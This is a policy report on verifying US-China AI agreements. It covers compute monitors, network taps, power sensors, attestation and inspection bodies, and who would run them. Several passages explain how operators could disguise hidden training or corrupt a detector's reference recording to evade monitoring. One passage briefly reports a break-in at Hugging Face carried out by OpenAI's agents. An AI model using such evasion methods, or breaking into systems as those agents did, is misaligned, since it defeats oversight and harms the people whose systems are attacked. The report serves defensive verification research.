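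If the data centre has a hidden cable or radio link, an operator could send the model out through it without the taps recording the transfer. The operator could also use the model inside the building and send out only a short answer, such as the design of a weapon component. Taps on the links between chips would help, because they would capture the data a training run produces as it happens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, lists making such taps and analysing their data as open problems.

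Nobody had built the gateway device when its designers published their paper in June 2026. They expected a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

### Measuring electric current

Sensors outside the chip can pick up its activity without relying on software the operator controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a current probe to an AI chip's power supply and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% accuracy on nine types of chip using the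 chips' built-in meters. These meters need no extra equipment, but an operator might falsify their readings.

Both teams then disguised the training. Most disguises failed, but one that mixed small updates to a model into other work cut detection to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48 and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Adding a check that looked for each individual update brought Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate back to at least 98%, though software trained on known disguises can still miss a new one.

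Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so inspectors don't have to guess how an operator might cheat. He tested it on one Nvidia H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The chip was declared to be either serving a language model or idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training in five disguises. In a separate day of recordings, he hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among normal service. The detector found them all, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

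The detector depends on an honest and complete recording of the declared work, and Kimpson's most useful results show what happens without one. When he left idling out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice at once. But when he added 18 windows of training, about a minute and a half in total, to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-disguised training completely and raised no extra alarms. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would have concluded that it worked. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and test the detector with well-disguised training.

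The experiment was much simpler than monitoring a real data centre. It used a small model of 168 million parameters on a single chip, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips trigger alarms at once, as they would in a large training run, but nobody has tested whether that works. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's detector was in alarm almost all the time during harmless but undeclared scientific computing.

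A chip's total energy use is much less informative than the pattern of its current. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect electricity meter. On an Nvidia A100, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format and the values being multiplied. An operator can therefore do its declared work with low-energy operations, let inspectors assume that the work used more energy, and use the difference for undeclared computation.

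Power meters can supplement reruns of a chip's declared work but are a poor substitute for them. An operator can do hidden work until either the spare energy or the spare time runs out. In the worst case, the declared work keeps the chip busy for 42% of the time, and the operator uses the other 58% for hidden work in a number format that runs twice as fast. The hidden work then amounts to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. This is an upper bound that a real operator may not reach, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed hid at least 41%. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and had every other advantage the study considered, the bound fell to 5.9%. If the same figure held for 10,000 H100s, they could still do 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work in about 20 days.

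### Signed reports, limited links and clean memory

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity or the software it is running. It could give the most detailed evidence of any method, and cloud customers already use simple versions to protect their data. But inspectors have to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and the secrecy of the key inside it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary. A chip with a hidden flaw or a stolen key would keep signing statements that the operator was complying, even if the operator was not.

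*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a separate guard processor that would sit next to the chip, examine its activity on the spot and release only the conclusion, for example that a run stayed within its declared limits. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone broke in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

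Inspectors could instead limit the connections between chips to make large training runs impractical. In their report, Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, the group needs to send out only about half a megabyte a second. To train a 200-billion-parameter model with other groups, it would have to share about 400 gigabytes of adjustments at every step, which would take nine days at that speed. Developers can compress these adjustments or exchange them less often, so the actual delay would be shorter. A single group could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days, so the method suits a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP better than one of 10²⁴. It needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code, but the operator could defeat it by adding a cable.

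Other ways of judging a chip's work from its connections look weaker. Traffic within a single server does little to distinguish training from inference, since both benefit from dividing work among neighbouring chips, as Scher and Thiergart note. They also give a low rating to recognising training by the number of chips in use. A cloud provider might notice one customer with thousands of chips, but a government that controls a whole data centre can split a large job into many that look small.

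Memory checks test whether a chip is holding undeclared data. Inspectors send the chip enough random data to fill all the memory that its declared work does not need, then immediately request a calculation that requires every bit of it. A chip that had kept a hidden model in that space could not return the result in time. The check covers only the moment when it is run, and it works only if the inspectors know how much memory there is and the chip can't quickly fetch data from elsewhere. To evade repeated checks, a hidden training run would have to save its weights outside the chip before each one and reload them afterwards, and the taps might record those transfers.

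Inspectors can start visiting data centres immediately. They can count chips, trace cables and install cameras, but they cannot see what a chip is computing. Only inspectors can find an extra cable that bypasses a tap or a limit on links.

| Method | What a clean result shows | What the inspectors must trust | Readiness in late 2026 | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training record with reruns | The declared run took place as recorded | Firmware, trusted cluster | Forgery unsolved | A bad forgery fails to match; a good one passes |
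| Network taps | Outgoing data came from declared work | The taps cover every way out | Designs and a pilot on one rack | A hidden link goes unnoticed |
| Current sensors | Activity resembles the declared work | An honest reference recording | Tests on single chips | Constant alarms, or silence if someone corrupted the recording |
| On-chip attestation | The chip runs approved software | Designer, factory, secret key | Simple versions on sale, not secure against a state | A stolen key produces valid reports |
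| Limits on links | Groups of chips cannot easily train together | No extra connections | Close to existing equipment | Only a visit reveals an extra cable |
| Memory checks | No hidden model in memory at that moment | Known memory size, no fast outside storage | Under development | A late answer, unless there is unknown memory |
| Inspectors on site | Chips and cables match the declaration | Free access to the whole building | Available now | Changes between visits go unseen |

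Most of these methods can fail without anyone noticing, so an agreement should combine ones that fail for different reasons. For example, a corrupted reference recording does not help an operator get a model past a network tap, and a hidden cable does not change the current the chips draw.

Two groups have begun testing combinations on real equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the British-based hardware engineering firm Amodo, says the firm is building a pilot with network taps and reruns on a rack of H200s and is also developing memory checks. The start-up Lucid Computing runs racks of H100s on which a government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the monitoring. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures, which should make the findings more credible than a developer's own account. Amodo gives no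 results for either project. It also sells expertise in this field and hosted the chip and sensors that Kimpson used.

### Three estimates of what is feasible

Three long reports from 2024 and 2025 assess the whole set of methods, and they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and his colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, external sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. The last three rely on people and need little preparation, but an operator could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

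Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computations could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. Their forecast depends on states installing simple verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by all sides, where they could examine sensitive computations without revealing them. Even if this work had begun when the report was published in July 2025, the rules would not be verifiable until mid-2030.

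Scher and Thiergart said in a November 2024 report that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. Yet they consider many agreements verifiable even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can do by hand much of what the missing technology would do. For example, inspectors who are allowed to read an operator's code have less need of a device that infers what the code is doing from the electric current.

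| | Usable with existing hardware | Needs development | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Secure chips, taps, sensors, trusted clusters | Depends on research progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources; not rules on computations | Verification hardware, a jointly checked data centre | About five years of serious effort |
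| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Most technical methods | Under two years for one guard processor, longer for most |

The proposals disagree mainly about how much access governments will allow. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, such as might follow a disaster. Harack and colleagues assume that states will want to protect even military uses of AI from inspectors, and their timetable is longer because technology must substitute for access. The history of arms control, including the American retreat on inspections during the INF talks, favours the more cautious assumption.

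The reports' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their teams overlap. Aaron Scher contributed to Harack's report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both Harack's and Baker's.

The 2026 experiments support parts of these estimates and weaken others. On a single chip, current sensors did better than Scher and Thiergart expected. They had doubted that anyone could classify a chip's work from its power use against a determined state, and no one has yet tested the sensors against such an opponent. The study of power meters, which Baker co-wrote, suggests that his technical layers are less independent than his earlier report implies. Sensors give tight limits only when inspectors can also rerun the declared work, and taps need the same reruns. If states cannot agree on a trusted cluster to do the reruns, or if forged records pass its tests, both layers lose much of their value.

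### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies all the time, instead of testing a finished model or visiting a few times a year.

Such evaluators could find out what a developer hopes to build, which hardware checks cannot show even if they establish that 20,000 chips trained a model for 35 days. Evaluators can read the plan for the run, look at test results as they come in and ask why someone cancelled a test. They can also learn of a run before it starts, whereas a snapshot or a current trace exists only once the chips are working. They may be the only practical way to check compliance with rules on automated AI research.

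Resident evaluators would also make two of Baker's other layers easier to use. An evaluator who talks to engineers every day can notice when two accounts of the same project disagree. An employee with doubts could speak to an evaluator on site instead of having to find a foreign inspectorate. However, a resident evaluator might still miss a run that only five loyal engineers know about.

Embedded evaluators can't report on a project they don't know about. American regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, yet in 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades whose risks its resident examiners had not recognised in time. Examiners who depend on a company for their desks, passes and explanations can also come to share the company's view of itself. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk, but their replacements would know less about where to look.

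An evaluator's nationality also matters in an international agreement. An American evaluator at an American company may reassure the US government but gives the Chinese government little reason for confidence, while a Chinese evaluator would see much that the company and the US government want to keep secret. The two governments might more easily accept evaluators from third countries, or a rule that each side's evaluators answer a fixed list of questions from the other side.

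Evaluators would be most useful alongside the hardware checks. If a company's job schedule lists a cluster as idle over a weekend but electric current sensors show that thousands of its chips were busy, the evaluator knows which engineers to ask, and the engineers know that the evaluator can check their answer against the sensor recording.

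## Sharing monitoring data without exposing secrets

An evaluator who checks a company's job schedule against sensor recordings also learns when the company trains its models, how often its runs fail and how much spare capacity it has. Rival companies and foreign military planners would like this information, so an agreement has to specify who sees which data.

| Who | Data needed | What it could learn beyond compliance |
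|---|---|---|
| Inspected firm | Its own records and a list of everything inspectors took away | The inspectors' test questions |
| Host state | Totals for each site, notice of discrepancies | Secrets of foreign firms and their customers |
| Technical secretariat | Chip lists, sensor readings, results of reruns | Training methods, military use and, with full access, model weights |
| Other parties | A finding for each declared site | Dates of coming models, national capacity in a crisis |
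| Public | Which states filed and whether they complied | Little, unless the filings include locations |

An inspection can reveal too much even to the inspected firm. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. A developer that has seen the questions can also train its model to pass the test.

Lists of chips and data centres are less sensitive than records of how the chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that records of use can include model weights and algorithms, which a competitor could exploit directly. A list of data centres would mainly help someone choose military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

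### How better monitoring can backfire

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology.

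Daley applies this history to the US-China agreement described earlier, on declaring large training runs. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might look at chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and the training job itself. The same evidence would show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets in older arms control.

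Daley adds that the trade-off gets worse as analysis improves. A series of harmless-looking totals can reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and a pattern of outages can reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Analysts can combine such reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. They can also store the reports and reanalyze them in five years with better software, so a cautious government also has to consider what a rival might learn later.

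A government that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. Daley bases the step about domestic opponents on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. There was real uncertainty about whether a country could hide a nuclear test in an underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the most favourable assumptions about how well a cavity could muffle the explosion, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig one and keep it secret.

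Some American critics would reject an agreement no matter how good the sensors were. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap.

Daley describes a mechanism and illustrates it from history, but does not measure its strength. The mechanism can also work in the opposite direction, because reciprocal inspection gives each government a reason to ask for less. In the INF talks, American officials reduced their demands after considering what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States. Daley also accepts that a country that expects a large and lasting lead would have little reason to join.

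His proposed remedy is a test he calls *filterability*. Monitoring passes only if it is technically and institutionally possible to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and if the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites a method that reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but says it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of large AI clusters could pass the test against a hostile state.

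*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) is more hopeful. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that rivals should first build ways to check each other and let trust follow. Dong says that others besides developers can hold tamper-evident records, and that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also complains that American safety standards serve as industrial policy too, which suggests that China would want to help design the tests as well as protect its data.

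### A monthly report from one site

Suppose an agreement limits a site with 10,000 H100s to 4 million chip-hours of training a month, out of the 7.2 million available in 30 days. At 40% utilisation, the limit equals about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator could send the secretariat its full log, a monthly total, or only a yes or no on whether it stayed within the limit.

The full log lists each job's owner, start and end times, and number of chips. A reader could identify the main training run, see how often it crashed and notice which jobs belonged to the defence ministry. Inspectors could also compare every line with the sensor readings.

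A monthly total hides all of those details, but the totals for a year bring some of them back:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (million chip-hours) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Within the limit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

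The site normally uses about 1.1 million chip-hours a month. In March and April it used 5.5 million more than usual, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it did nearly the same in August and September. An analyst would guess that the company starts a large run every five months and that the next is due in January. If the company released new models in June and November, she would also know that it needs about two months to prepare a model for release. The low figure for November might mean that something broke down or that someone moved the chips to other urgent work. If the army held a major exercise that month, she would look for a connection.

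Data that seem harmless on their own have exposed secrets. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) cites an investigation that found that presidential bodyguards had revealed the movements of heads of state by recording their own runs on the fitness app Strava.

The analyst learns from twelve answers of "yes" only that the site never exceeded 4 million chip-hours in a month, and it could have been idle all year. This protection disappears if the other side can choose new limits and ask again. Each answer can halve the range of possible totals, so seven questions are enough to find a month's figure to the nearest 100,000 chip-hours. The agreement therefore has to fix the question in advance and allow it only once a month.

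A secretariat that receives only a "yes" cannot tell whether it is true. One compromise, based on a method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is for the operator to send the secretariat a hash of each hour's log and later disclose the logs for hours that the secretariat picks at random. As with the training segments, 59 checks give about a 95% chance of exposing a log in which 5% of the hours are false. Checking 59 of a month's 720 hours discloses only 8% of that month's log, but after a year of monthly checks the secretariat would have seen 708 hours, almost a full month's worth.

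### Who or what reads the full log

Someone or something has to examine the sensitive records to produce a yes-or-no answer that others can believe. Traditionally, this is an inspector working under managed access, which means agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to whether banned chemicals are present.

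The INF Treaty had similar limits. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). They watched every truck that left to make sure that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. The SS-20 had the same first stage as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts developed a detector that could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. It notes that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Chip-hours are easier to measure, because sensors can at least record whether a chip is busy.

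Managed access needs little new technology, but it takes many inspectors and escorts. Inspectors can also learn more than they need to, and no rule can make them forget it. At Votkinsk, for example, they could count trucks as well as check them. Harack argues that software is safer in this respect, because both sides can read the code beforehand and confirm that it keeps and sends only what the check requires.

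States can also agree on the equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before take-off to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, at the agreed resolution, or may supply the aircraft itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar approach for data centres. Both sides would use the same simple, published designs, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. They would also keep the devices off the internet to prevent them from sending extra data. Precise monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions in total. A well-hidden extra function could still leak data, and so could ordinary readings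 if inspectors took them home.

The two sides could run the analysis in a joint data centre, a larger version of the trusted cluster described earlier. The inspectors supply and guard the computers. The inspected side controls what leaves the building by blocking radio signals, watching the screens and searching people on their way out. Only the result of the agreed test may leave. At $30,000 per chip, 1,000 H100s would cost $30 million, not counting the building, security and staff. A bribed guard could still smuggle data out, although AI companies run the same risk in their own buildings.

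Confidential computing tries to provide the same protection inside an ordinary data centre. Each side encrypts its data so that only an approved program on specific hardware can read them. The hardware blocks all other access while the program runs, then signs the result. Harack describes a pilot in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected one another's code and ran it on data that none of them had to reveal. Microsoft also sells such a service, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that customers can check which versions of the model and software Microsoft has approved.

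Confidential computing is cheap to try because recent AI chips already include it, but it is much less convincing as protection against a major government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies of this type. If a flaw is in the hardware, the only remedy may be new chips, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he works, similarly distinguishes protecting traffic statistics from protecting the formula for Coca-Cola.

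Scale is another difficulty. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes splitting a model's computation into blocks and replaying each one inside protected hardware, so the whole model never has to fit inside it. The paper still describes producing and checking the evidence as resource-intensive for large language models.

The last option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated in early 2025 that proving a language model's output this way takes about 500,000 times as much computation as running the model. On the same chip, a 13-billion-parameter model could produce 668 tokens per second, but proving a single token took 803 seconds. Proving one second of the model's output would therefore take more than six days. Even if the method became a thousand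 times more efficient, it would still require far too much computation for a large training run.

The monthly report is a more promising use. Proving that 720 hourly readings add up to less than 4 million requires only simple arithmetic. But the proof wouldn't show whether the readings were true, so a trusted meter would have to sign each one. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines checks that depend on an outside judgement or measurement, and notes limits on verifying them quickly even without secrecy. *Private Proofs of When and Where* explores another narrow use, proving that a chip is in an American data centre without revealing which one.

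A zero-knowledge proof can still reveal secrets through the statement it proves. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that a reader could reconstruct a secret system if the public rule is so specific that only that system could satisfy it. In the monthly example, a proof for a limit of 4 million chip-hours reveals little, but a limit written to match one company's planned run would reveal the size of that run. The time it takes to produce the evidence can also be a clue.

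Secret tests are a problem for all of the automated methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that one country write a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, for another to run on its models' inputs and outputs. The classifier would report only "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee cut off from outside networks would examine anything the classifier rejected. But if the code were secret, the country that wrote it might make the classifier reject any text that mentioned a certain submarine, and so learn where engineers were working on it. If the country running the classifier can read the code, it can prevent this, but it can also learn how to get banned text past the classifier. A separate group could review the code for both countries, but both would have to trust that group.

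The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes some combination of confidential computing, add-on meters, redesigned chips and neutral data centres as promising. It warns that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every state, and that add-on meters cannot show what a chip is computing. Expert estimates for verification built into hardware ranged from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager all took part in the discussion behind the brief, so it is not an independent check on the other studies.

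Because these estimates are so far apart, governments have good reason to begin joint tests before they negotiate limits. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification a relatively safe subject for rivals to research together, though they warn that a partner could plant a back door in shared equipment. In the meantime, states that urgently want an agreement can rely more on human inspectors, but they would give up more secrets.

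### Rules for keeping and opening records

A secretariat that keeps every report forever builds up the archive that Daley worries about. But if the operator deletes its log after a week, inspectors cannot open the hours of the log they choose at the end of the month. The agreement could let the secretariat keep the hashes for many years, because they reveal almost nothing without the log. The log could stay with the operator, encrypted and in the operator's own country, until the secretariat has finished that month's checks. If the secretariat finds a discrepancy, the operator would have to keep the relevant part of the log until the parties resolve it. The operator would delete the rest, so a whistleblower who comes forward a year later may find the supporting evidence gone.

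Keeping records of a model's use for longer would add little cost. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing the data costs about 0.01% as much as processing them. The obstacle is privacy, because the data may include medical records or classified text, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep nothing. Large customers could store their own data and provide them on request. Small customers could be exempt, provided that inspectors checked a few to confirm that they existed and were small.

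Access rules should limit how much information a check can release, as well as who receives it. Neither a one-bit answer nor a report of a few kilobytes can hold a model's weights. But a few kilobytes can describe a valuable algorithm, so a size limit protects weights much better than it protects algorithms. Negotiators should decide in advance how much more inspectors may see when a check fails, because a host already under suspicion will not want to negotiate further access.

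Penalties for a breach of confidentiality work mainly as a deterrent, because nobody can return a stolen secret. The secretariat would have to tell the affected state quickly, and that state would want the right to stop sending data, as countries can when a partner mishandles exchanged bank records. A state that had broken the agreement might then claim a breach of confidentiality to escape inspection. To prevent this, the sensors should keep recording and the operator should keep sending hashes during a suspension, and only the opening of logs should pause. Inspectors could check the logs from that period once the dispute was over.

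The inspected state also needs proof that the secretariat is following its own rules. Each time staff opened a record, the system could record this in a ledger that both sides hold, showing who opened it, why, and what they passed on. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a ledger for disclosures from confidential AI systems. That ledger's security still depends on someone reviewing the trusted components, either through published code or through an outside assessor. A ledger would also not capture what an inspector memorised, and it could not constrain an intelligence agency that learned the same facts elsewhere.

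Auditors should test how much the permitted reports reveal. They could give a team of analysts a year of reports from an imaginary company, along with the kind of satellite images and news that would be public, and ask them to work out the company's training schedule and spare capacity. If the team succeeded, the parties could replace totals with yes-or-no answers or report less often. They should repeat the exercise regularly, because newer software might let analysts work out what they couldn't before.

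## Who would run the system and who would pay

Governments could choose among five kinds of host to employ the inspectors, engineers and analysts that monitoring requires: a new agency created by treaty, an existing UN body, a secretariat shared by the United States and China, a coalition with its own technical body, and a network of national AI institutes. The hosts differ most in whether their staff could enter a data centre and in which governments could stop them.

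### What the UN can collect now

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 (Legit.ng, *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*). Its 40 members assess existing research for governments, and their mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

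The UN scientific panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a week before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covered seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security and human rights, and was meant to give member states a shared evidence base.

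In September the panel published its first brief on a single event, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the brief counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July and that the evaluation group METR had published the same figures in August. The panel can therefore analyse an incident that a company and outside investigators have already described, but it cannot demand the company's logs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres could only encourage experts at AI companies to engage with the panel's work.

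The Geneva dialogue can collect governments' accounts of their own policies and their offers to share methods. It has no authority to demand a list of chips or to visit a data centre. Its next session is in New York in May 2027, and before then a developer with 10,000 H100s could complete the 17-day training run described earlier many times.

Giving the panel a role in judging compliance would probably be a mistake. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such panels need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and decline when they lose the balance between the two. If the panel accused a powerful member of cheating, that member would be less likely to accept its scientific findings.

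Some governments want a stronger body. In September, 22 of the UN's 193 members adopted a declaration, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, that pointed to the need for an independent supervisor. Guterres noted a call for states to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". But President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

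An existing agency would also need new powers. The IAEA has experienced inspectors, but its statute limits it to nuclear matters, and two-thirds of its members must ratify any amendment. Members approved an amendment to enlarge its board in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it. The UN Security Council can act faster, as it did when it created an inspectorate for Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

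### Two governments or a coalition

The United States and China could start with a small joint staff. Argentina and Brazil have shared a nuclear accounting agency since 1991, with inspectors from each country visiting the other's plants. The two countries had been rivals, but neither had nuclear weapons, and both had new civilian governments that wanted better relations.

Washington and Beijing have promised to keep humans involved in certain military decisions and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but the plans are vague. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text that calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese text that calls it the "AI Dialogue", and neither quoted passage mentions staff or money. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced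 models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

A joint staff would have to come from national agencies, and neither the United States nor China has an agency ready to supply it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which the officials who know how to test advanced models don't have the power to make decisions, and those who have it lack the knowledge. In the United States, the main testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which relies on voluntary agreements with companies. The White House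 forced out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing evaluations. China has the further problem that responsibility is split among agencies.

Asia Society uses this gap to explain why an earlier US-China channel, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American president. Diplomats and White House generalists ran it, and no technical agency had a stake in keeping it going. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because new administrations also drop projects that have good technical staff. Still, an office with its own engineers and budget line would be harder to abandon than a series of meetings.

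The most detailed plan for a coalition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It would create two governing bodies. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve short-notice challenge inspections. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, with divisions for tracking chips, checking how owners use them, controlling research and combining information. Its director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council could recall them at any time.

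The draft deals with the slowness of large treaties by letting very few governments decide, whereas 189 governments need to agree under the Biological Weapons Convention. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general could change a compute threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The drawback of this design is that each Council member has a veto. Positive decisions require consensus, and any member can also overrule the technical body. If the consensus rule covers challenge inspections, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it, and negotiators could copy that rule. Scher and his colleagues partly compensate for the vetoes by having the two countries run parallel verification efforts,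 with information from the technical body. Each could then reach its own conclusion even if the coalition never issued one.

Any agreement with formal members is awkward because Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

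### A network that already has the experts

National AI institutes employ many of the public officials who know how to test models, and several already cooperate through an international network. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, written after the Geneva dialogue, proposes building on these institutes instead of creating more organisations. It compares the resulting system to the internet, which works through shared standards rather than a central authority. The institutes would agree on how to report incidents, exchange tests and keep an up-to-date map of what each country can do.

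The network could begin at once because it would need no treaty, but without one it would have no right to enter any facility. Its members see only what companies and governments choose to show them, so it could develop a reliable way to count chips but could not require anyone to let their chips be counted. China is also not a member of the existing network.

The table compares the hosts. Its ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and on how long earlier agencies took to set up. The IAEA opened less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and the chemical weapons agency opened four years after states began signing its treaty.

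| Host | Access to chips and sites | Expertise at the start | Speed | Legitimacy | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty agency | Whatever the treaty grants | Must recruit | Four years or more | High if most states join | Any state whose chips matter, by staying out |
| Existing UN body | None without a new mandate | Inspectors, few AI specialists | Slow | Highest | US or China in the Security Council; many states elsewhere |
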